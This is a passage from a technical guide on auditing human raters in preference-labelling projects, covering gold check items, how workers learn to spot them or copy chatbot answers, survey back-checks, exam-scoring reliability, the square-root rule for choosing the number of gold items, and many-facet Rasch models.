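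Alternatively, a misleading cue may draw every rater to the wrong answer on 45% of the comparisons. The model would be certain but wrong about those comparisons. The algorithm could select them with the wrong answer listed as correct, so biased raters would pass and a rater who saw through the cue would lose the bonus.

Expert review solves the second problem but not the first. An expert can correct a wrong answer on the candidate list, but cannot review comparisons that the algorithm left off it.

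Using somebody else's reward model only partly solves the problem, because that model may have learned similar biases from other raters. The 90% agreement in the datasets does not rule this out, since the labels may share the model's bias.

A simple test can reveal some of these problems. The project calculates the score of an imaginary rater who always picks the longer answer, then repeats the calculation for raters who always pick the more confident answer, the answer with a list, or the answer on the left. If the longer answer is correct in 80% of the gold items, a rater can score 80% without reading any of them.

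A better response is to separate certainty from ease. An expert can be certain of an answer that raters find hard, such as a dose that anyone can verify in a reference book but few people will look up. Experts can write such items for suspect contexts, planting errors and making two versions of each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference data tagged by task category, objectivity and controversy. A project with similar tags could also sample objective, uncontroversial comparisons from every category, without ranking them by a reward model's certainty, and have experts settle the answers.

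Having experts write check items takes far more time than running a program. If an expert needs two hours to write an item, check it and produce its second version, ten items in each of the hypothetical project's 20 categories take 400 hours. Ten items in each of the four most suspect categories take 80. The smaller plan relies on the list of suspect categories being right, and leaves random audits to find problems in the other 16.

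Planting an error can also leave a clumsy sentence that shows raters the item is a check, and a writer's invented mistake may be easier to spot than the assistant's own. Errors that auditors find in the current assistant's answers are therefore valuable for building gold items.

### How raters recognise gold items

Raters can recognise even an ordinary-looking item if it appears too often. If all 50 raters in the invented project get the same gold items, any two who compare notes can identify them, because those are the only comparisons both have seen.

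Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, designed a system that detects gold items automatically. A browser plug-in turns each task into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. Similar tasks produce similar fingerprints, so changing a number or a few words does not hide a repeat. The server groups matching fingerprints and counts how often each group appears. Because a project has few gold items and shows them to many workers, the counts tend to form two clusters. Once a statistical model can separate the clusters, the plug-in warns workers which tasks are probably gold.

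The researchers simulated the attack on the records of real labelling jobs. Their simulated workers spent time only on flagged tasks and guessed on any gold item the system missed. In one job, 4.3% of the questions were gold and each question received five judgements. Workers saved about half their time, and their average accuracy on gold items never fell below the 70% needed to stay on the job. In some simulations of another job, workers finished in a fifth of the original time. These results assume that every worker takes part, and the time saved is negligible if only one in ten does.

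In an experiment with real workers, Checco and colleagues recruited 244 people to classify reviews of shoes and clothes, and gave some of them a plug-in that correctly flagged every gold item. These workers spent longer on the flagged items, but their accuracy on the others did not fall. Average accuracy per page was 87.3% with the plug-in and 79.4% without it. The researchers suggest that knowing where the tests are may reduce stress. But the experiment was short, and participants knew that the people running the task had supplied the plug-in. A rater who finds a way to recognise gold during months of paid work may behave differently.

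Several obvious defences are weak or expensive. Showing the least-used gold item each time made no significant difference in the simulations. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the crowd work. Keeping raters on the project for longer helps, because fewer people then see each gold item. Generating new gold items with a program could also work if they differ enough to produce different fingerprints.

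Some projects reveal gold items on purpose. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs and, after each gold item, showed them the correct boxes beside their own. The average overlap between workers' boxes and the correct ones was 73.7 out of 100 without gold and 75.5 when about every fifth task was visible gold. It reached 79.3 when the researchers also displayed a running score, paid bonuses and blocked workers who repeatedly failed. Because they added these measures together, the source of the extra gain is unclear. Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker workers leaving.

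The timing of the feedback mattered too. Quality declined over time when all the visible gold came at the start, but stayed steady when workers continued to receive it. Starting with frequent gold and then reducing it also kept quality steady, and used 11 gold items per 100 tasks instead of 20.

Feedback lets workers report faulty gold items, which Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend allowing. It also tells them which items are gold, and they can pass that on. A project that uses gold items for both training and measurement should therefore keep two pools, a training pool that it reveals and a test pool that it never reveals. Both pools need the same balance of features. If the longer answer is correct in most of the training examples, the feedback may teach raters to prefer longer answers.

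### Raters who ask an AI

A rater can also paste the comparison into a chatbot and copy its choice. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured similar behaviour by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 5% of the workers, equivalent to two or three people in a workforce of 50, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

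Although the average is low, the details are less reassuring for preference work. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not screen. About 55% involved subjective or personal responses, such as preferences and evaluations. Longer tasks were more likely to involve assistance. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. The true rate of assistance may be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues could see only ChatGPT use, and three-quarters of the participants used another AI service more than once a month.

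Participants' use of AI depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their written answers and their copying and pasting. They estimated that under 10% of participants used AI on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, though they had no direct proof of who had used it. They found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

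AI agents that complete whole surveys are a separate problem, apparently still a rare one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who built an AI survey-taker, objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not shared the tool.

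Standard attention checks offer little protection against AI agents. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Westwood's agent got past 99.8% of them. Video checks may work better. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI agents. However, a rater could still watch the video and then ask a chatbot to do the comparison.

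Passing an instructed-response item is therefore weaker evidence of human attention than it used to be. Items that are easy for a reward model have the same weakness. They are probably easy for a chatbot too, so a rater who delegates everything to one could have one of the best gold scores on the project.

The resulting labels may be accurate where a question has a factual answer, but they may also import the chatbot's biases, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in language models but not in people. People also tend to follow an AI's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted them so often that their labels moved towards the model's. They were no faster than the other annotators but were more confident.

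Some projects allow AI assistance. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* mentions using language models and web search. A gold score then measures the rater and the tools together, so the project should record which tools each rater used.

Where raters are banned from using AI, the project can test every candidate gold item on several current chatbots first. An item that they all get right cannot reveal copying. An item is more useful if a chatbot consistently gets it wrong and an expert can prove the right answer. A rater who repeats many of the chatbot's mistakes deserves a closer look, although people can make the same mistakes unaided. Copying text from the page and switching browser tabs are further clues, but a rater who uses a chatbot on a second device need not do either.

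### Writing, piloting, rotating and retiring items

The procedure below combines these findings with some practical arithmetic. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Choose a suspect context and write down the mistake that a biased rater would make. For confident medical answers, the mistake is choosing the surer answer when it is wrong.

2. Start from a recent comparison in that context, with answers from the current assistant. Use an error that an auditor has found, or plant one. Make a second version with the suspect feature on the other answer, and save the source that proves which answer is correct.

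3. Ask another expert to judge both versions without seeing the listed answer. If the experts disagree and the source does not settle the matter, discard the item.

4. Balance the set. The correct answer should be on the left about half the time, and should be the longer and the surer one about half the time. Then calculate the scores of the imaginary raters who follow a single cue. Each should be close to 50%.

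5. Pilot each version with about 20 raters. Don't discard an item just because most of them fail it, since that would remove the items that reveal a shared bias. If 9 of 20 pass one version and 19 of 20 pass the other, the item is probably working. If most people fail both versions, check the listed answer again and then look for a different bias.

6. Test whether the items are recognisable. Mix them with an equal number of ordinary comparisons and ask a few people to guess which are planted. If three people judge 40 comparisons each, chance alone would give about 60 correct guesses out of 120. More than about 70 suggests that something gives the items away.

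7. Limit how often each item appears. If 50 raters each see 40 gold items, a pool of 40 means that every rater sees every item. A pool of 200 reduces this to ten raters per item. To disguise the repeats, give 200 ordinary comparisons to ten raters each as well. That takes 1,800 extra labels, or about 2% of the project, and means that a repeated comparison is gold only half the time. Checco and colleagues did not test this particular mix, but it removes the difference in frequency on which their attack depends.

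8. Hold back a random half of each new batch. When the reserve items enter use, compare their pass rate with that of the older half over the same weeks. The halves should be equally difficult, so a higher pass rate on the older items suggests that raters have learned to recognise them. With 100 answers to each half, pass rates of 95% and 80% would differ by more than the margin of error, which is about 9 points.

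9. Retire an item when it has reached its limit of showings, when feedback or a leak has revealed it, or when the facts behind it change. Replace items written for an old version of the assistant if its answers no longer resemble the current ones. Retired items can go into the training pool if their answers are still correct. Keep a record of who saw each item, when they saw it and why it was retired, so that anyone who reads an old gold score can tell what it measured.

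## Deciding how many checks each rater gets and scoring the results

A project with a pool of gold items must decide how many to give each rater and what to conclude from a score such as 17 out of 20. Survey organisations and exam boards face the same questions about their staff, so their routines are a useful starting point. However, the percentage of work that surveys usually check suits a different kind of error.

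### Re-contacting survey respondents

Some survey interviewers invent answers to avoid a difficult visit. To catch them, survey organisations recontact a sample of respondents, which they call a back-check or reinterview. The European Social Survey (2024) tells its agencies to back-check 10% of face-to-face interviews. The procedure below combines its rules with *Backchecks*, a guide by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA).

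1. Tell interviewers that checks will take place, how the selection works and what happens if a check finds a problem. Do not tell them which interviews you will check.
2. Every two weeks, pick at least one of each interviewer's recent respondents at random. Pick more for interviewers who have done more interviews.
3. Send somebody else to do the check, without the original answers. The European Social Survey allows two weeks for this. IPA recommends three days, because delay is the strongest predictor of mismatches in its own projects.
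4. Ask whether the interview took place, how long it lasted and a few questions whose answers should not have changed, such as the respondent's age.
5. Add checks on interviewers with suspicious records, such as very short interviews or few telephone numbers for respondents.
6. If an interviewer appears to have falsified data, check all of that person's remaining interviews.

Other guidance gives similar percentages. J-PAL's *Data quality checks*, a guide for research teams, recommends checking at least 10%, with at least one respondent per interviewer. IPA asks for 10% or 40 interviews a week, whichever is more, and for heavier checking in the first few weeks. The *Data Falsification Task Force Report* (2022) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) gives roughly 5–15%, although the US Current Population Survey re-contacts respondents from only about 2% of its interviews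 each month.

A few checks can catch an interviewer who fabricates interviews, because honest interviewers invent none and one invented interview is enough to identify a dishonest one. If an interviewer invents 8 of 40 interviews, four random checks have a 61% chance of including at least one of them. The chance of detection is a little lower because memories are unreliable. In an early study that AAPOR cites, 14 of 100 people who had not been interviewed said they had been. Preference raters are harder to judge, because good raters also make mistakes. A rater who is right 90% of the time will get at least one of four checks wrong about a third of the time.

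Checking suspicious cases is a good way to find fabrication. AAPOR describes a study in which random reinterviews found one falsifier in 1,706 cases, while reinterviews targeting interviewers with unusual records found ten in 1,737. But a sample of suspicious cases cannot show how common a problem is across the whole workforce, so organisations often use both random and targeted checks.

J-PAL points out that a mismatch is not always the interviewer's fault, since the respondent may have changed their answer or the question may be unreliable. Preference audits have the same problem when unclear instructions lead the rater and the expert to different answers. Back-checks can still reveal more than fraud. Udry (2026) used them in nine large household surveys and found that interviewer effects were inconsistent with classical measurement error, which is random noise unrelated to the true answer.

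### Tests and seeded responses in exam scoring

Exam scoring is closer to preference work, because raters judge written material and experts can score the same material first. ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examinations, describes a training course in which raters practise on responses that experts have already scored, discuss the reasons for those scores and take a test before they may score real exams. Checks continue after raters qualify. Avant Assessment's *Humans at the Heart* describes a testing company that requires near-perfect accuracy on its qualification test and then puts one expert-scored response into every batch of 25.

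Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied such a system at full scale. In spring 2017, about 1.7 million US students took English tests that included short written answers, which raters scored from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to match the expert score on at least 70% of the responses in either of two ten-response sets, with no score in that set two points away from the expert's. After qualifying, raters received expert-scored responses as 5% of their work. A second rater independently scored 15% of all responses. Supervisors used the results of both checks to decide whose work to audit.

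The data cover 1,329 raters in 98 teams, who gave 644,670 scores to 15,087 expert-scored responses to 432 exam questions. That is about 485 checks per rater and 43 per response. Palermo measured error as the distance between the rater's score and the expert's. The average error was about 0.16 points, and since most errors were one point, raters gave the wrong score about 15% of the time. Palermo then used a statistical model to divide the variance in error among its possible sources.

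| Source of variance in error | Share | What a large share would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.7% | Some teams are much less accurate than others |
| Rater | 2.9% | Some raters are much less accurate than others |
| Exam question | 2.9% | Some questions are much harder to score than others |
| Individual response | 22.1% | Raters in general struggle with particular responses |
| Residual | 71.4% | Errors that none of the above explains |

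Raters' experience, education and current work as a teacher made no detectable difference to their accuracy, and remote raters did as well as those on site. Evening raters were slightly less accurate. The responses mattered more. Sophisticated vocabulary and varied sentences made a response harder to score, and writing tasks were harder to score than research tasks. Palermo suggests the writing tasks were harder partly because their rubrics were more general. These features of the responses and tasks explained about 13% of the variance between responses.

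### What the variance shares imply

A scheme that scores only the rater addresses 2.9% of the variance. In these data, a rater one standard deviation worse than average had an error of about 0.23, compared with 0.16 on average. If the exam board knew every rater's true accuracy and dismissed the worst tenth, average error would fall only from 0.162 to about 0.150, assuming accuracy follows a bell curve. Most errors would remain because they come from raters of ordinary ability.

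The comparison may understate the value of testing raters, since the data exclude people who failed to qualify. Raters may well differ more in preference projects with weaker recruitment. The scores also come from one year of one testing programme, and Palermo works for a scoring company.

A serious problem can also account for only a small share of the variance in errors. In the invented project with 50 raters, the gap between the bad category and the other 19 accounts for just 3.9%. The shares are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular context is safe.

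A residual this large would appear even if every error were a matter of chance. An event that happens 16.2% of the time has a variance of 0.162 × 0.838, or 0.136. Teams, raters, questions and responses together account for 0.040 of this, which leaves 0.096, close to the study's residual of 0.100. Palermo mentions that interactions between raters and material may contribute to the residual, but its size alone doesn't show that raters are good at some material and bad at other material.

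An auditor also can't separate chance from interaction by the size of the residual. If a rater scores a response once and gets it wrong, the rater may have slipped or may always get that response wrong, and the residual is the same either way. Palermo's measure also removes the direction of each error, so a rater who scores one kind of response too high and another too low looks the same as one who errs at random. Finding context-dependent bias requires signed errors and a model that includes the context.

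### Why short tests are unreliable

The same figures show how little a short test reveals about a rater. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between raters. Palermo found a variance of 0.004 between raters and 0.136 from everything else. If each rater gets $n$ randomly chosen responses, the reliability of the average is

$$R_n = \frac{0.004}{0.004 + 0.136/n}$$

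A test's reliability is about 0.23 with 10 responses, 0.37 with 20 and 0.75 with 100. *Rater Certification Tests* (Attali, 2019) likewise concludes that certification tests, and the calibration tests that raters take before a shift, have relatively low reliability. As expected with such low reliability, raters in Palermo's data who scored ten points higher on the qualification test had errors less than 0.01 lower. Giving a score two points off during qualification was a somewhat better warning sign. Raters who did so went on to have errors about 0.02 higher than comparable colleagues.

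Longer tests should better predict a rater's later accuracy. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, gave 45 raters a 75-response test, then 100 more responses from the same exam, and found that raters who were more accurate on the test tended to be more accurate on the later responses.

Low reliability also means that extreme scores exaggerate. Suppose a rater gets 13 of 20 right, or 65%, in a workforce like Palermo's where the average is 84%. With a reliability of 0.37, the best estimate of the rater's accuracy lies 37% of the way from the average to the observed score:

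$$84 + 0.37 \times (65 - 84) = 77\%$$

The rater is probably below average, but not by 19 points.

### An interval for 17 out of 20

A project should report a range with each rater's score. The familiar margin of error works badly for small samples with high scores. For 17 out of 20, it gives a range of 69% to 101%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. If the rater gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ items right, the interval is

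$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.85$ and $n = 20$, this is 0.794 ± 0.154, or 64% to 95%. A rater who gets 17 out of 20 could be excellent or could be wrong on a third of the work. The table shows how slowly the range narrows.

| Correct answers | Range for the rater's true accuracy |
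|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| 34 of 40 | 71–93% |
| 85 of 100 | 77–91% |
| 340 of 400 | 81–88% |

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It depends on the gold items resembling a random sample of the rater's work, and it becomes misleading if most of them are easy.

### What a fixed pass mark does

Many schemes use a pass mark to turn the score into a decision. Suppose a different workforce of 50 has 40 good raters, who are right 90% of the time, and 10 weak raters, who are right 75% of the time. The table gives the expected results of one test.

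| Pass mark | Good raters removed, out of 40 | Weak raters kept, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 17 of 20 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 18 of 20 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| 85 of 100 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

With 20 items, many raters are misclassified whatever the pass mark. At a pass mark of 17, about 5 of the 13 raters who fail are good. A lower mark passes most of the good raters but also passes four of the weak ones, and a higher mark fails a third of the good raters. A longer test reduces both kinds of mistake.

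Repeating the test makes the problem worse if one failure is enough for dismissal. A good rater has an 87% chance of passing a test that requires 17 correct answers out of 20, but only an 18% chance of passing twelve monthly tests with fresh items. The project would therefore dismiss most of its good raters within a year.

Giving raters a second chance makes weak raters more likely to pass. In Palermo's study, raters had to score at least 7 out of 10 on either of two sets to qualify. If we ignore the ban on two-point errors, a rater who is right 60% of the time has a 62% chance of passing under this rule. Preference comparisons have only two possible answers, so a rater who guessed at random would pass 31% of the time. The exam board could tolerate a weak entrance test because hundreds of checks followed it.

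A safer rule allows a third outcome. If the project wants raters to be right at least 80% of the time, it can act when the whole 95% interval lies below 80%, stop testing when the whole interval lies above it, and otherwise give more gold items. With 20 items, 12 or fewer correct answers are too few, and only a perfect score is good enough. Scores from 13 to 19 call for more checks because 20 items do not contain enough information for a firmer verdict. A project that tests 50 raters should still expect two or three of the intervals to miss the rater's true accuracy.

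### The square-root rule

More gold items give better estimates of each rater, but leave less time for real work. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out the best balance for tasks with numerical answers, such as guessing prices. In their basic model, worker $j$'s answer to question $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + b_j + \xi_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the true value, $b_j$ is the worker's constant bias, and $\xi_{ij}$ is normally distributed random noise. The noise has the same variance, $\sigma^2$, for every worker, so workers differ only in bias.

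Suppose each worker answers $L$ questions, of which $k$ are gold. The project estimates a worker's bias by averaging the worker's errors on the gold items. This estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. The project then subtracts the estimated bias from the worker's other answers, each of which has its own noise of $\sigma^2$. A corrected answer therefore has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

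For each real question, the project averages the corrected answers of several workers. The number of answers per question is proportional to $L - k$, because each gold item takes the place of a real one. The expected squared error of the final estimates is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{L - k}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k^2 + 2k = L$, so the best number of gold items is

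$$k = \sqrt{L + 1} - 1 \approx \sqrt{L}$$

For 400 answers, this comes to 19 gold items, just under 5% of the work. For the 2,000 labels per rater in the invented project, it comes to 44 gold items, about 2%. The share falls as the workload grows because the same estimate of bias applies to more answers.

The exact number of gold items matters little. With 400 answers, using either 10 or 40 raises the expected error by about 3% or less. Using only one raises it by about 80%, and with none, this method cannot estimate the bias.

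Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested the rule on forecasts of 245 American football games by 386 people, and the number of gold items it recommended was close to the number that worked best. On price guesses by 155 students, the best number tended to be higher than the rule predicted, but following the rule reduced accuracy only slightly. The students all tended to guess too low, so averaging their uncorrected guesses would have given an estimate that was also too low.

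The paper's second method also estimates bias by comparing workers' answers to real questions with one another. In theory it needs fewer gold items, about $L/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ real questions. But when the researchers simulated biased workers and used a model that assumed no bias, the best number of gold items rose to almost half the workload, and the results were worse than those of the simpler method. The second method also requires several workers to answer each question, whereas the invented project buys one label per comparison.

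### Extending the rule to several contexts

The square-root rule assumes that each worker has one bias. The extension below is a new derivation from the same model, and nobody has tested it on preference data. Suppose a rater has a separate bias in each of $C$ equally common contexts, and the project divides the $k$ gold items evenly among them. Each bias estimate now rests on $k/C$ items, so its variance is $C\sigma^2/k$. The expected error is proportional to

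$$\frac{1 + C/k}{L - k}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k^2 + 2Ck = CL$, and therefore

$$k = \sqrt{C^2 + CL} - C$$

With one context, this is the original rule. (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derive a formula of the same form, with 3 in place of $C$, for workers who differ in both bias and noise.)

| Contexts | Gold items per 400 answers | Per context | Gold items per 2,000 answers | Per context |
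|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 54 | 5.4 | 132 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 72 | 3.6 | 181 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 270 | 5.4 |

Measuring a rater's bias separately in each context takes many gold items. If each rater gives 400 answers across 50 contexts, and a quarter of those answers are on gold items, each context gets only two gold items per rater. A bias estimate from two items has a variance of $\sigma^2/2$, so using it to correct a single answer helps only if the true bias is larger than about $0.7\sigma$, and can do harm otherwise. A project should divide its work into many contexts only where it has reason to expect large differences in bias between them.

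The numbers are a rough guide for preference work, because preference labels are choices, and a project cannot simply subtract a bias from a choice. It could adjust how much weight each label gets, but the formula does not cover that. The derivation also assumes that the contexts are known in advance and that a rater's bias in one context is unrelated to their bias in the others. If the biases are related, a model that shares information between contexts needs fewer items.

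### More raters or more gold items

In the invented project, which has 20 categories, each rater would get about nine gold items per category under the extended rule. That is far too few to judge one rater in one category, because a rater who answers five of the nine correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 27% to 81%. But 50 raters would give 450 answers per category, enough to measure the group's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points if the answers were independent.

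The 450 answers are not independent if many raters answer the same items. With Palermo's variances, the margin of error is about 11 points if 45 raters answer each of ten items, and about 4 points if three raters answer each of 150 items. The second design needs fifteen times as many gold items, and the rule leaves out the expert time it takes to make them.

Ten items per category, which would take 400 hours at the earlier rate, could therefore be enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 87% to 55% if the mistakes are spread over many comparisons. If the raters all fail the same 45% of comparisons, ten randomly chosen items would leave a margin of error of about 31 points, and only more items could reduce it.

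## Measuring bias that differs between contexts

A rater who gets five of nine medical gold items right may be careless, may have been given items that everyone finds hard, or may be weaker in medicine than in other areas. An auditor cannot tell which from the score alone. Exam boards face the same problem with essay scores, and the statistical model they use for it also works for preference labels with a few changes.

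### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam researchers use the word facet for anything that systematically affects scores. In an essay exam, according to the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), the facets include the writer's proficiency, the difficulty of the task and the characteristics of the raters. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, combines them in one equation. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, a paper on clinical exams, gives it in this form:

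$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - F_k$$

The left side compares the chance that person $n$ gets a score of $k$ from rater $j$ on task $i$ with the chance of a score one point lower. It is the logarithm of the odds, and its unit is the logit. Zero logits means that the two scores are equally likely. The right side has four terms:

- $B_n$ is the quality of the person's work.
- $D_i$ is the difficulty of the task.
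- $C_j$ is the severity of the rater, meaning a general tendency to give lower scores than the work deserves.
- $F_k$ is a threshold, which measures how hard it is to get from $k-1$ to $k$ on the scale. A four-point scale has three thresholds.

Suppose a writer has a quality of 1.0, the task has a difficulty of 0.2 and the threshold is −0.5. For a rater whose severity is 0.5, the log-odds of the higher of the two scores are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8 logits, which is a 69% chance. For a lenient rater whose severity is −0.5, the chance is 86%. Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, it can estimate the score an average rater would have given.

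### Testing whether severity depends on the context

The equation gives each rater a single severity, so it assumes that a rater is equally harsh in every context. When a rater's severity varies with context, psychometricians call this differential rater functioning. *Rater effects*, a journal editorial, defines it as a fluctuation between harsh and lenient ratings that depends on an identifiable aspect of the situation, such as the group of examinees, the scoring criterion or the type of task.

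To measure it, the analyst adds an interaction, which is a separate term for each combination of rater and task:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - I_{ij} - F_k$$

If $I_{ij}$ is positive, rater $j$ is harsher on task $i$ than the rater's overall severity and the task's difficulty would predict. The analyst then divides the estimate by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\hat I_{ij}}{SE(\hat I_{ij})}$$

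With many ratings and no bias, $t$ falls outside −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. Winsteps' *Table 13 Bias report*, a manual page for the Facets program, recommends a slightly wider range for small samples, with the number of ratings minus two as the degrees of freedom.

*Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* gives an example of this calculation from a management test at a Chinese company. One rater's scores put a candidate's ability at 0.52 logits, compared with 1.80 expected under the model. The difference was −1.28 with a standard error of 0.61, so $t$ was about −2.1. The researchers concluded that the rater had been too severe with this candidate. But they tested 390 rater-candidate pairs, and chance alone should produce about 18 values that large, so a single one is weak evidence of bias.

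The size of a bias matters as well as its $t$ value, because thousands of ratings can make even a trivial bias statistically significant. The manual for *analyze_dff*, a function in the statistical language R, uses size bands that ETS developed for biased test questions. A difference under 0.43 logits is negligible and one of 0.64 or more is large. The function gives no result for combinations with fewer than ten ratings. By default, it also applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The manual for *estimate_bias*, another R function, advises using $t$ values to screen for problems, not as formal proof.

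### Raters in a German language exam

*Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) applied the model to a German language exam for foreign applicants to German universities. In April 2002, 29 trained raters scored the writing of 1,359 people on three criteria: overall impression, treatment of the task and language. Another part of the analysis covered speaking, where 31 raters scored 1,348 people on up to nine tasks. Two raters independently scored each performance.

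Raters differed greatly in severity despite their training. The gap between the harshest and most lenient writing raters was 4.26 logits, about a third of the gap between the best and worst writers. Correcting for severity would have changed the final grade of 13.5% of people in the writing section and 17.1% in the speaking section. One person whose essay went to the harshest rater would have moved up to the top grade.

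Eckes then tested for interactions. The table gives the share of combinations whose standardised bias, a statistic similar to $t$, was at least 2 in either direction.

| Combination | Number tested | Share with a large value |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: rater and criterion | 87 | 37.9% |
| Speaking: rater and task | 279 | 15.4% |
| Writing: rater and examinee | 2,568 | 3.6% |
| Speaking: rater and examinee | 2,481 | 2.6% |

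Eckes concluded that raters were substantially less consistent across criteria and tasks than across examinees. The variation across criteria and tasks is well established, since chance would produce large values in only about 5% of combinations. The contrast with examinees is less certain, because a rater gave about 90 scores on each writing criterion but only three to each essay, and a bias is much harder to detect from three scores. By a rough calculation, if raters had varied as much across examinees as across criteria, only about 6% of the rater–examinee values would have been large, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

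The usual summary fit statistics, which measure how far a rater's scores differ from the model's predictions, did not reveal these interactions. Every writing rater was within the conventional limits. Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* explains that these statistics may miss a small systematic bias because random variation in the rater's scores can hide it, and recommends testing the important combinations directly.

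Eckes also looked for gender bias, which was possible because scripts and recordings carried the examinees' full names. Only one of the 58 combinations of writing rater and gender had a large bias value, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in writing, but the scores cannot show whether the women wrote better or every rater favoured them. Eckes concluded that the raters as a group were not biased because earlier research had also found a small advantage for women.

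Any model that learns only from raters' scores needs some assumption of this kind. In *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018) analyse Slovenian school-leaving essays and explicitly require the raters' biases to add up to zero. A bias that every rater shares therefore becomes part of the essays' estimated quality. Gold items and audits remove the need for this assumption, provided the experts do not share the bias.

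### Modelling whether a label is right

General severity cancels out when a rater compares two answers, so the useful quantity here is accuracy. Let $p$ be the probability that rater $j$ picks the correct answer to gold item $i$ in context $c$. An adapted model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + a_j + b_c + h_{jc} - d_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the log-odds of a correct label from a typical rater in an ordinary context. The term $a_j$ is the rater's general advantage over a typical rater, $b_c$ is the effect of the context on all raters, and $h_{jc}$ is any further effect of the context on this rater. The last term, $d_i$, is the item's difficulty compared with other items in the same context. Without it, two unusually hard items could make raters seem less accurate across the whole context.

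In the invented project with 50 raters, labels are right 87% of the time in 19 categories, which is 1.90 logits (log(0.87/0.13)). In the bad category they are right 55% of the time, or 0.20 logits. The effect of the bad category, $b_c$, is therefore −1.70. The model would subtract the same 1.70 from every rater who had no special weakness in the category, however accurate that rater was overall.

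| Accuracy in ordinary categories | Log-odds | Log-odds in the bad category | Accuracy in the bad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.24 | 78% |
| 87% | 1.90 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 75% | 1.10 | −0.60 | 35% |

A rater who is normally right 95% of the time should therefore be right 78% of the time in the category. If that rater were right only 55% of the time there, the interaction $h_{jc}$ would be $0.20 - 1.24 = -1.04$.

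In the invented project, all 50 raters have the same weakness, so every $h_{jc}$ is zero and a test for differential rater functioning would find nothing. The weakness appears only in $b_c$, so an analyst who uses the exam boards' methods must inspect the context effects as well as the interactions.

A simpler check compares each rater's score in each category with the number expected from the rater's overall accuracy. Suppose each rater answers nine gold items per category, the number that the extended square-root rule recommended. At 87% accuracy, the expected number correct is 7.83 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{9 \times 0.87 \times 0.13}$, or 1.01. A rater who gets five right has

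$$z = \frac{5 - 7.83}{1.01} = -2.8$$

If the project flags every value below −2, it will flag anyone with five or fewer correct answers. On average, this catches 32 of the 50 raters in the bad category and mistakenly flags about one rater in each of the other 19 categories. No single flag is convincing, but 32 flags in one category clearly show that the category has a problem.

Holm's correction would be a poor choice here. With 1,000 tests, its first step would flag a rater only if they got two or fewer of the nine items right. That would remove almost all the false flags but keep only two or three of the 32 true ones. It is better to combine the raters' answers before testing, as in the earlier estimate of the group's accuracy from ten items per category.

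### Finding the direction of the bias

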